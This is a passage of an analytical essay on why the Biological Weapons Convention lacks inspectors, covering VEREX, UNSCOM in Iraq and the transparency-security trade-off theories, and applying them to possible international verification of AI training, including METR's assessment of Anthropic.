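Nuclear inspectors rely on a kind of bookkeeping called material accounting. They take the amount of plutonium a store held at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − stock counted.

If the gap between the nuclear material in a facility's records and the amount measured is too large to be measurement error, the operator has to explain it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a gap matters.

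The same sum is of little use for bacteria. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample and later destroy it, so the formula would need figures for growth and destruction that only the operator knows. Biology also has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms, because a contagious organism multiplies in its victims and a small quantity may be enough to do great harm. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill 2023), an introduction from the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that the accounting methods of the nuclear and chemical regimes do not carry over to biology.

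Regrowth also means that a violator may not need a stockpile. A government could keep a small sample, a trained team and a suitable factory, and produce the weapon only when it wanted one, so inspectors would learn little from finding empty storerooms. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) points out that some modern factories use disposable equipment and can switch quickly between products. Inspectors can therefore infer less about a plant's use from its layout than they once could.

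Vaccine makers and brewers use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme would, and the sites are numerous and often small. Revill cites a count of laboratories at the highest level of biological containment that found 51 in operation, 3 under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries. About half are smaller than a tennis court. Far more laboratories work at lower levels, and a weapons programme would not need the highest level.

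Inspectors would also have to establish purpose, which no instrument can measure. Dutch delegates remarked in 1992 that nobody should expect to find a building with a sign identifying it as a biological weapons centre. Inspectors would have to look for things that don't fit the official explanation, such as a secretive laboratory that never publishes, or a ministry that buys ordinary equipment through a front company. Revill lists a number of these signs, including a government's repeated refusal to answer other parties' questions. Lawful laboratories also have secrets, however, and Revill cautions that most of the signs prove little on their own.

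### Proof, detection and deterrence

People who disagree about whether inspectors could verify the Convention often have different aims in mind. The most demanding aim is to prove compliance, which means showing that nobody anywhere in a country is doing forbidden work. No inspectorate can do this for any weapon, as Iran's secret nuclear sites showed.

A more modest aim is to detect a militarily significant violation, one large enough to affect a war, early enough for other states to respond. Arms control specialists often call this standard adequate or effective verification. It is easier to meet because an army that means to rely on a biological weapon has to test it, produce it, fit it to a delivery system and train people to use it, and each step leaves evidence that inspectors could find. A few people preparing an assassination would leave much less evidence. Revill, Borrie and Lennane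 quote Åke Sellström, a veteran of inspections in Iraq and Syria, who considers small but strategically significant programmes very hard to detect.

Deterrence can work with even less certainty. Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *L* if inspectors caught it, and that the chance of getting caught is *p*. Cheating pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L,

so inspection deters a calculating government once *p* exceeds G ÷ (G + L). If getting caught would cost four times as much as cheating would gain, a 20% chance is enough. Inspectors with only a 10% chance of success each year would pass that level in the third year, and would have a 41% chance of catching the programme within five (1 − 0.9⁵).

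Real governments misjudge risks, and *L* may be small if other states do nothing about a violation. Revill stresses that verification depends on states' willingness to enforce a treaty even when doing so is inconvenient. Still, even if inspectors could never prove compliance, they might deter most governments from cheating.

### The VEREX study

The parties have examined the technical options together only once. In September 1991, a few months after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological programme, the Third Review Conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (1993), usually called VEREX, short for "verification experts". The Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth chaired its four meetings in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. Its mandate was to identify measures that could determine whether a party was developing, producing or keeping forbidden agents or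 weapons, and to examine them "from a scientific and technical standpoint", leaving for later the question of whether governments would accept them.

The experts settled on 21 measures:

| Where | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Information monitoring | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; information sharing among states; exchange visits by scientists |
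| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Surveillance by satellite, by aircraft and from the ground |
| Off-site | Inspection from outside the boundary | Sampling; observation; auditing of records |
| On-site | Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| On-site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination of staff |
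| On-site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by resident personnel |

They judged each measure by six criteria. Three concerned effectiveness: how much information the measure would provide and of what quality, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, and whether it could resolve doubts about compliance. The other three were the technology and staff required, the financial, legal and safety implications, and the effect on research, industry and trade secrets.

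The experts rated many of the off-site measures poorly. They thought satellites were unlikely to detect a violation, because a weapons laboratory has no distinctive appearance from above. Sampling outside a site's boundary carried a high risk of both false alarms and missed violations. Scanning publications was cheap and unobtrusive but provided only partial information. No government would declare a weapons plant, but declarations still gave inspectors a baseline. If a government left out a site that others already knew about, the omission itself would be suspicious.

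VEREX concluded that no single measure could settle whether a party was complying, but that some measures would strengthen the Convention. It also analysed five combinations of measures on paper, including one that joined declarations with information sharing, satellite images and visual inspection. The experts called it synergy when a combination could do more than its parts added together. Suppose a plant declares that it makes a veterinary vaccine. Trade data show how much raw material it has bought, and a visit shows how much vaccine its equipment could produce. None of these facts is suspicious alone, but the operator would struggle to explain buying ten times more raw material than the declared vaccine requires. The experts added that combinations could also compound weaknesses. They also noted that they had not designed a verification system, which was outside their mandate.

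They left a serious problem unsolved. According to a paper they attached, many of the measures would first require agreed lists of agents and quantities, which were difficult to draw up. Such lists need not weaken the general purpose criterion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows.

In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) find that many of the 21 measures are redundant today and could be intrusive when taken together. They cite interviewing, monitoring and examining laboratory staff as an example of overlap. Their objection about intrusiveness is stronger than the one about redundancy, because the case for combining measures depends on checking one source against another, which requires some overlap.

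### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Even accurate inspections produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Imagine 10,000 relevant sites in the world, 5 of them illicit. Inspectors visit them all, correctly flag 90% of the illicit sites, and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. On average they flag 4.5 guilty sites (0.9 × 5) and about 500 innocent ones (0.05 × 9,995). The share of flagged sites that are guilty is

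4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 499.75) = 0.9%,

or fewer than 1 in 100. Catching every illicit site would barely help, because the share would still be just under 1%. Cutting the false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 4%.

A flag therefore justifies further investigation but is far from enough to support an accusation. Inspectors could give the flagged sites a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, so that an innocent site that failed the first test is no more likely than any other innocent site to fail the second. They could then apply a third test to the sites that failed both.

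| After | Illicit sites still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Share that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Two tests | 4.1 | 25 | 14% |
| Three tests | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74% |

Inspectors who insisted on three failures to gain this confidence would miss more than a quarter of the illicit sites, compared with a tenth after one test.

The calculation also depends heavily on the tests being independent. A military laboratory that develops vaccines in secret may fail every test that treats secrecy as suspicious, and repeating such tests would only make inspectors more confident in a wrong conclusion. They would learn more from different kinds of evidence, such as purchase records, interviews and samples, which is the statistical argument for VEREX's combinations. Good intelligence would also help. If a tip narrowed the search to 50 sites, one of them illicit,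 about 27% of the sites that failed a single test would be illicit.

No plausible inspectorate could visit all 10,000 sites. Revill reports that negotiators in the 1990s envisaged an organisation of about 250 people that would carry out around 100 visits and inspections a year, at an annual cost of $30 million (about $53 million in 2023 prices). At that rate, it would need a century to visit every site in the example and about five years to visit just the flagged ones. Money is a smaller obstacle than choosing the right hundred sites. The proposed cost falls between the verification budgets of the chemical weapons inspectorate ($32.4 million in 2023) and the IAEA ($164.3 million in 2022).

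### Trials at willing sites

Several governments tested inspections on their own territory while VEREX was meeting. The Netherlands and Canada held a joint trial at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, a small factory for developing production methods. All three reported giving inspectors access without compromising commercial secrets. The VEREX report records this finding but adds that the parties would need to do more work on protecting such secrets before reaching consensus.

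These trials are useful evidence about the burden on industry but weak evidence about detection, because the hosts cooperated and nobody was hiding a weapon. The governments that ran them also wanted to know whether inspection could work, and a company worried about its secrets might have reported a worse experience.

Later visits were even less intrusive. In December 2013 France invited experts from other member states to visit two of its laboratories to test peer review, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), and Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands reviewed one another in 2015. The hosts focused on subjects such as laboratory safety, legislation and export controls. Such visits can build confidence among governments that already cooperate, but a government hiding a violation can decline to take part.

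### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Inspectors faced a much harder test in Iraq. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, and Iraq wanted their approval so that sanctions would end. Tucker (1996) describes how the inspectors first tried to establish what Iraq had done, then destroyed weapons and plants, and finally monitored dual-use sites and sensitive imports and exports.

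In 1991, Iraq admitted only to biological weapons research at one site. It had already cleaned its production sites, removed documents and prepared cover stories, according to *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), a review by the UN inspectors. It presented Al Hakam, its main production plant, as a future factory for vaccines or animal feed.

Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 and returned in each of the next three years. They noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a poor business case for making animal feed there. But their samples tested negative at the only laboratory that analysed them, and the plant's safety containment seemed too basic for work with dangerous organisms. The inspectors later recognised that they had judged the plant by the safety standards of richer countries, which Iraq had not followed. According to CBW Events, a 1994 report concluded that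 nobody could use the site to produce biological weapons and that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities.

Import records cast doubt on Iraq's declarations. In the autumn of 1994, UNSCOM tried to account for the equipment and growth media (nutrients for microbes) that Iraq had acquired, according to a UN document reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, a summary of an account by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth media before 1991. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused. Iraq said that hospitals had used the other 20 to diagnose patients, but the types and amounts were wrong for that purpose. By then, inspections and interviews had also convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's declarations were fundamentally wrong, according to the Iraq Inquiry,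 Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents at Al Hakam.

Iraq was still hiding a good deal when Hussein Kamel, the head of its weapons programmes and a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, defected in August 1995. It then acknowledged production at two civilian sites, a factory for foot-and-mouth disease vaccine and an agricultural research centre. Until Kamel left, Iraq had also denied filling any warheads, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*.

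The vaccine factory is a severe example of the dual-use problem. Inspectors had visited it repeatedly since 1991 and recognised that it could make weapons agents, but accepted it as legitimate because Iraq had not altered the original design. They took no samples there before 1995. The UN review concludes that inspectors will struggle to detect the conversion of a lawful factory to weapons production if the conversion is brief and requires only minor adjustments.

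The case of the growth media suggests that accounting can sometimes work in biology. Inspectors could not account for the organisms, but they could account for the media the organisms consumed, because Iraq had bought it abroad in bulk and the sellers had records. A country that made its own media, or bought it in small lots over many years, would be much harder to trace. The method was also imprecise. After the July admission, UNSCOM calculated that Iraq could have made several times more toxin than it declared.

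According to the UN review, a comprehensive inspection regime can't entirely miss a programme like Iraq's. That seems fair for a programme of that size, but the inspectors needed four years and powers that only a defeated country would accept. They were also looking for evidence of past production, which Iraq had time to remove. A government still running a programme would have more to hide, though it might also have more warning of a visit.

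Kraatz-Wadsack judges that the monitoring of 1995 to 1998 deterred Iraq from restarting its biological weapons programme, since nobody has found evidence of forbidden biological work in those years. But investigators also found no revived programme from the years after the inspectors left, so something else may have restrained Iraq. There is better evidence that inspections restrained Iraq's missile work. Iraq kept within the inspectors' technical limits while they were in the country, then developed a missile that exceeded the permitted range while they were away from 1998 to 2002.

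Iraq also shows how much harder it is to prove that a country has disarmed than to detect its weapons. In 1991 it secretly destroyed its stock of the nerve agent VX, along with the records, which made it almost impossible to show later that the weapons were gone. When Iraq eventually admitted having made 3.9 tonnes, inspectors could not confirm how much it had made or what had happened to it. They still listed VX as an unresolved disarmament issue in March 2003, the month the American-led invasion began.

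### What newer tools could add

Some of VEREX's measures have improved a great deal. Revill and colleagues report that commercial satellites in the early 1990s could distinguish objects about 5 to 10 metres across, whereas buyers can now get images with a resolution of 30 centimetres. Researchers can now search publications and trade records online. Sequencing machines can read the genetic material of every organism in a sample, so an inspector no longer has to guess in advance what to test for. Sequencing would have given inspectors a better chance at Al Hakam, provided some trace had survived the cleaning. A sharper satellite image would have helped less, because the inspectors had already seen the bunkers and air defences from the ground.

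Zakaria and Naik propose using newer tools of this kind and reporting the results differently. Analysts would compare the parties' yearly reports with health data, patents, trade flows and other open sources, and inspectors would use portable sequencers and sensors on site. Each party would then receive a grade, from full to incomplete compliance, and those that lacked money or expertise would get help instead of blame.

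The grades would mostly measure how well a country reports and regulates its biology. A government with thorough reports and regulations could get the top grade while hiding a weapons programme. Zakaria and Naik acknowledge that their mechanisms cannot establish a violation, and say that only investigating an outbreak could. Waiting for an outbreak would be too late for a treaty that bans possession. Their claim is also too pessimistic, since UNSCOM exposed Iraq's programme without an outbreak. Their scheme is better suited to building confidence than to deterring or detecting violations, the other two aims they set for verification.

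*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concentrates on record-keeping. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot anomalies in their production data, and laboratory regulators could do something similar with inventories, access logs and equipment records. A distributed ledger, a shared record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, could show that a laboratory had not rewritten its files before an inspection, though not that the original entries were true.

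Smith and colleagues are more sceptical about using AI to judge compliance, which President Trump put on the agenda in September 2025 when he promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". They call the idea largely conceptual. Public data on biology are patchy and easy to misread, peaceful and forbidden research often look alike, and the Convention has no body to hear a government's appeal against an AI system's finding.

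Software that screened 10,000 sites overnight with the accuracy assumed earlier would still flag about 500 innocent ones. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* warns that such a system could also flag open countries too often because they publish more. Of the 113 parties that submitted yearly reports in 2025, 74 kept them from the public, so a system trained on public data would have little information about those countries. The article recommends a voluntary one-year pilot in which AI would suggest questions for governments to ask one another and human analysts would review them. This is a sensible use of AI because a mistaken question does far less damage than a false accusation.

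### Infeasible, or only difficult

*3D BIO* (Lentzos, 2015) reports that some governments consider a ban on biological weapons inherently impossible to verify. The United States took a similar position in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection protocol, saying the text would not improve its ability to verify compliance (Dando and Whitby, 2024). Sceptics can point to Iraq, where trained inspectors with extraordinary powers visited the main production plant for years without proving what it was, and accepted a second plant as innocent. There are now more laboratories, and a programme could fit into a smaller space.

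Revill and colleagues cite specialists who think inspectors could identify violations by combining many sources of information and looking for unusual patterns. They recommend a second VEREX to review the technology, along with agreed procedures for raising and investigating suspicions. Kraatz-Wadsack considers unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors UNSCOM's most powerful tool. Lentzos would start with voluntary site visits, so governments could gain experience and build a corps of inspectors before negotiating anything binding.

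Much of this disagreement comes from using different standards for verification. The sceptics are right that inspectors could not prove compliance or reliably find a small team, and new technology is unlikely to change that soon. Adequate verification against a large state programme looks possible, because such a programme needs supplies, buildings and many people, and UNSCOM found one from such evidence before anyone defected. Doubts about access are harder to answer, because UNSCOM could return to the same plant year after year and demand explanations from a government under sanctions, whereas an inspectorate on the scale planned in the 1990s would have made about 100 visits a year worldwide.

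On this evidence, biology's features make inspection slow, expensive and intrusive, and leave small programmes largely out of its reach. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that they make inspection impossible. A government could reasonably decide that the benefits of such a system do not justify these drawbacks, but another government with the same technical facts could decide differently.

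## Why some technologies are harder to inspect than others

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying with a treaty may also learn things that would help its enemies. This transparency-security trade-off is the main theoretical support for premise 2. A technology's features affect how much inspectors need to see and what else they learn in the process, and therefore whether governments will let them in.

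### A model of arming and monitoring

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to avoid an arms race, even though arms races are expensive and both sides could often gain from an agreement. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole explanation, because a state can make cheating visible by letting the other side inspect.

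In their model, state B can arm and state A watches it. In each round, A either acts against B (such as by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces) or offers to settle their disputes. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still pay to arm in secret, though the attempt may fail in that round. A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to if B has opened itself to monitoring. But openness may also reveal information that would help A in a war or an arms race, such as weak points in B's defences.

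Without a deal, B arms and A may respond, which leaves both worse off. A deal avoids these losses, and A can use part of what it gains to reward B for complying. If A's own spies and satellites are good enough to deter cheating, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise B has to grant enough access to deter it from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the access needed for deterrence is more than B can safely grant, no deal is possible.

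If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B would grant enough access to make cheating pointless. The great military value of a technology such as AI would therefore not by itself rule out an agreement. This result assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is doubtful for a small biological weapons team. The model also has no false alarms, while biological inspections would probably produce a great many. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would not change their results, but that deals become harder to sustain as the number rises, since a state might be punished even though it had complied.

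### A simplified example

The following numbers are invented, and the example is much simpler than the model, which derives both limits from repeated bargaining. Suppose B opens a share *a* of its relevant sites, and A's chance of catching a violation is

p = 0.1 + 0.8a.

If B would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating successfully, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. B therefore has to open at least half its sites.

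Suppose also that full access would give A secrets worth 100 units in a conflict, that partial access would give it a proportional share, and that the deal is worth 30 units to A. A will keep the deal only while the secrets it has gained are worth no more than 30 units, so B can safely open at most 30% of its sites. That is too few to reassure A, so the deal fails even though both sides want it.

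| Situation | Access needed | Access B can safely grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 30% | No deal |
| Fewer secrets near the sites (worth 40 units) | 50% | 75% | Deal with inspectors |
| Better satellites (50% chance of detection without any access) | None | 30% | Deal without inspectors |
| Fewer secrets, but cheating gains four times what getting caught costs | 88% | 75% | No deal |

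How much access inspectors need also depends on the rule they are checking. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. To check the weapons ban, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

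Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. One involved Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein did so because he feared for his safety. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

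This supports the model but fits poorly with premise 2, because the secrets that made inspection dangerous were about a dictator's bodyguards and had little to do with the features of biology or chemistry.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily spot one. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have realised that Britain could not keep its promise to defend it.

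In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The Americans first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower ones. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would do little harm to Soviet military power. The missiles had hardly changed since the earlier, failed talks, so the agreement depended on better procedures and a different political judgement.

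The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so they classify technologies along two dimensions instead of relying on that label.

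Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert a civilian version to military use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Inspectors examining such a technology are likely to learn about the host's other weapons and industries, which makes each visit riskier for the host.

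| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal (long-range missiles since 1970) | Visits are risky, but little inspection is needed (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection is needed, but states can tolerate it (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone": intrusive inspection is needed and states will not accept it (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

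Low integration makes nuclear technology easier to inspect. Inspectors need extensive access to civilian plants, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry. The officials raised no security concerns beyond that industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

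Anti-satellite weapons are in the dead zone, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspection could reveal too much. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a good way to prove that it was harmless. By then both countries used satellites for many military and commercial purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information disclosed in inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

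### How the data set treats biology

Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Some of these technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. By their own assessment, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The test is broad, but the same two researchers devised the categories, coded the cases and judged the fit.

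Their coding is least convincing on the comparison that matters most for the Convention:

| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Military integration | Civilian integration | Where they place it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, since 1945 | Hard to tell apart | Low | Low | Intrusive inspection possible |
| Chemical, since 1850 | Hard to tell apart | Low | High | Intrusive inspection possible |
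| Biological, 1915–1953 | Hard to tell apart | Low | Low | Intrusive inspection possible |
| Biological, since 1953 | Hard to tell apart | Low | High | Dead zone |

Vaynman and Volpe code chemical technology and modern biology identically on both dimensions, yet place only biology in the dead zone. They exclude chemical technology because chemical weapons had a narrow military role, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. The two dimensions, as coded, therefore cannot explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the Convention does not. The data set rates each dimension only as high or low. A finer scale might separate the two technologies, since biological agents can be microscopic and a chemical arsenal requires bulk materials.

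The Convention is the only agreement they find in the dead zone. They call it the "sole exception" and argue that it still fits the theory because its verification problems made it a flawed institution. This is reasonable if the theory predicts that states will reject inspectors. But their hypothesis is that such conditions "doom" agreements, and nearly every state has joined this one. They rate the support for their theory as moderate, which seems fair. The theory is consistent with both an AI agreement without inspectors and no AI agreement, so it does little to show which is more likely.

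The dates also make integration a better explanation for the later failure to add inspectors to the Convention than for their original absence. Vaynman and Volpe move biology into the dead zone in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But states had finished drafting the Convention by 1972, and in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Volpe writes that the range of uses exploded only in 1973, when techniques for genetically modifying organisms became available. The United States approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. Volpe does say that the drafters already recognised that biotechnology was spreading through science and industry.

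### Three kinds of AI activity

AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe leave out those that only support or improve weapons, but they predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and governments would fear that such access would expose other weapons and commercial products. Volpe's essay places foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, in the dead zone alongside biotechnology. These predictions extend the theory beyond the cases used to test it. They also treat AI as a single technology, although training a model, using it and possessing a copy pose different problems for inspectors.

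How hard frontier training is to inspect depends largely on the rule. The same run may produce a model for both office and military use, so a ban on *military* training would be in the dead zone. If a treaty covered every run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to determine each run's purpose. They could look for large concentrations of chips and power, which are fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary computing. Integration would still be high, because data centres have many other uses. Frontier training under such a rule would therefore be closest to warships and aircraft, for which states have relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections.

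Volpe recommends this sort of narrow rule for technologies in the dead zone, but warns that it can become less useful over time. In 1987 several states agreed to limit exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Large military drones were easy to recognise, so governments could monitor the rule without inspections. By 2012 the rule covered only 7% of drone systems, because smaller ones had become common. A size limit on AI training runs could similarly become less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute.

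Using a model is much further into the dead zone. A hospital and an army can run the same model on the same chips, and often inspectors could tell what it is for only by reading the questions and answers. Records of those exchanges may be more sensitive than anything inspectors could learn by counting chips. Integration is also extremely high.

A ban on possessing released model weights also falls in the dead zone. The file is the same whatever its owner intends, and, more importantly, inspectors looking for hidden copies would have to search vast numbers of computers, exposing everything else stored on them. Released weights are still hard to classify because they are no longer secret, so inspecting a copy would reveal nothing about the developer that the public could not learn by downloading it.

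### How better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley places frontier compute between missiles in fixed silos and biotechnology in how hard it is to inspect. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To check the declarations, each might ask for records of the other's chip stocks, network traffic and computing activity. Those records could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

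Better analysis makes these records more useful both for checking compliance and for spying. An AI system that can detect an undeclared run may also work out a laboratory's research schedule, especially if it combines the records with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Before handing over data, a government also has to consider what a rival might learn from it with future AI systems.

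Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict what it shares, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand more proof. Inspectors then need more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

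The access needed in the simplified example was a fixed number, but in practice governments argue about it. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and how much doubt to accept was a political judgment. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

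Daley's loop is plausible, but he supports it with historical parallels and has no AI agreement to test it on. Better monitoring has also helped negotiators. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first limits on long-range missiles possible, because the two sides no longer had to admit inspectors. AI could have either effect, depending partly on whether it improves what states can see from outside or only what they can learn from records they must give each other.

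Daley also limits the argument to states that want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring, even if the monitoring revealed no other secrets.

### METR's access to Anthropic

A recent assessment of an AI company shows a milder form of the trade-off. From August to October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent more than eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute and staffing. METR, which accepted no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been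 surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that best showed how fast the company was progressing could apparently also have helped its competitors catch up.

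But the arrangement partly worked. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

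This is close to one of Coe and Vaynman's remedies, in which a third party sees the secrets and reports only on compliance. It works only if both sides trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else confidential. Anthropic chose to admit METR, and readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement. China would be unlikely to accept an American organisation's assurance about an American company, and the United States would probably be as suspicious of a Chinese evaluator. METR had full access but still reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

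### What the theory leaves open

Premise 2 is stronger than the claims in either study. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology does not determine whether states cooperate. They estimate its effect while holding constant other causes, such as the balance of power and domestic politics. Their theory supports the weaker claim that a technology's features make inspection easier or harder.

The coding is also open to dispute, even between studies that share an author. Talks on freezing long-range missiles failed in the 1960s, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because both countries had moved them into underground silos while space rockets kept using open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, but they suggest different policies for AI. Negotiators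 could invest in better sensors, or require states to separate military from civilian computing so that outsiders could tell them apart.

Privacy-preserving checks might loosen the trade-off by reducing what inspectors learn. A chip could use cryptography to prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data, much as the missile sensor revealed only limited information about a closed container. Daley calls the general requirement filterability, meaning that inspectors should receive only the facts that bear on compliance and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that such methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. The methods also could not limit what that state's intelligence services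 learned from other sources.

If filterability worked, inspectors could check more without learning anything extra, and inspections of large training runs might become as acceptable as inspections of nuclear plants. Filterability would help less in biology, where inspectors often have to judge purpose from a laboratory's whole pattern of work. States could test these methods before agreeing on a treaty, as an international group of scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That group worked for two decades, and Daley doubts that AI negotiators can wait that long.

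## Why the Convention never gained inspectors

Premise 3 is that the Convention has no inspectors because of features of biology itself. Governments have considered inspections in three periods, from 1968 to 1972, from 1995 to 2001 and since 2022, and each time some of them said that biology was too hard to inspect. But governments sometimes give technical reasons for political choices, so premise 3 needs evidence that the technical difficulty affected their decisions.

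### The bargain of 1968 to 1972

In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons at a disarmament conference in Geneva. It admitted in its working paper that nobody could verify such a ban in the usual sense, because medical and veterinary laboratories needed the same organisms, but it recommended the ban anyway. Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, so it had little to lose, and it expected talks on chemical weapons to stall because several armies still valued those weapons. British officials also doubted that anyone could verify a chemical ban, so the difficulty of verification was not their reason for treating biological weapons separately.

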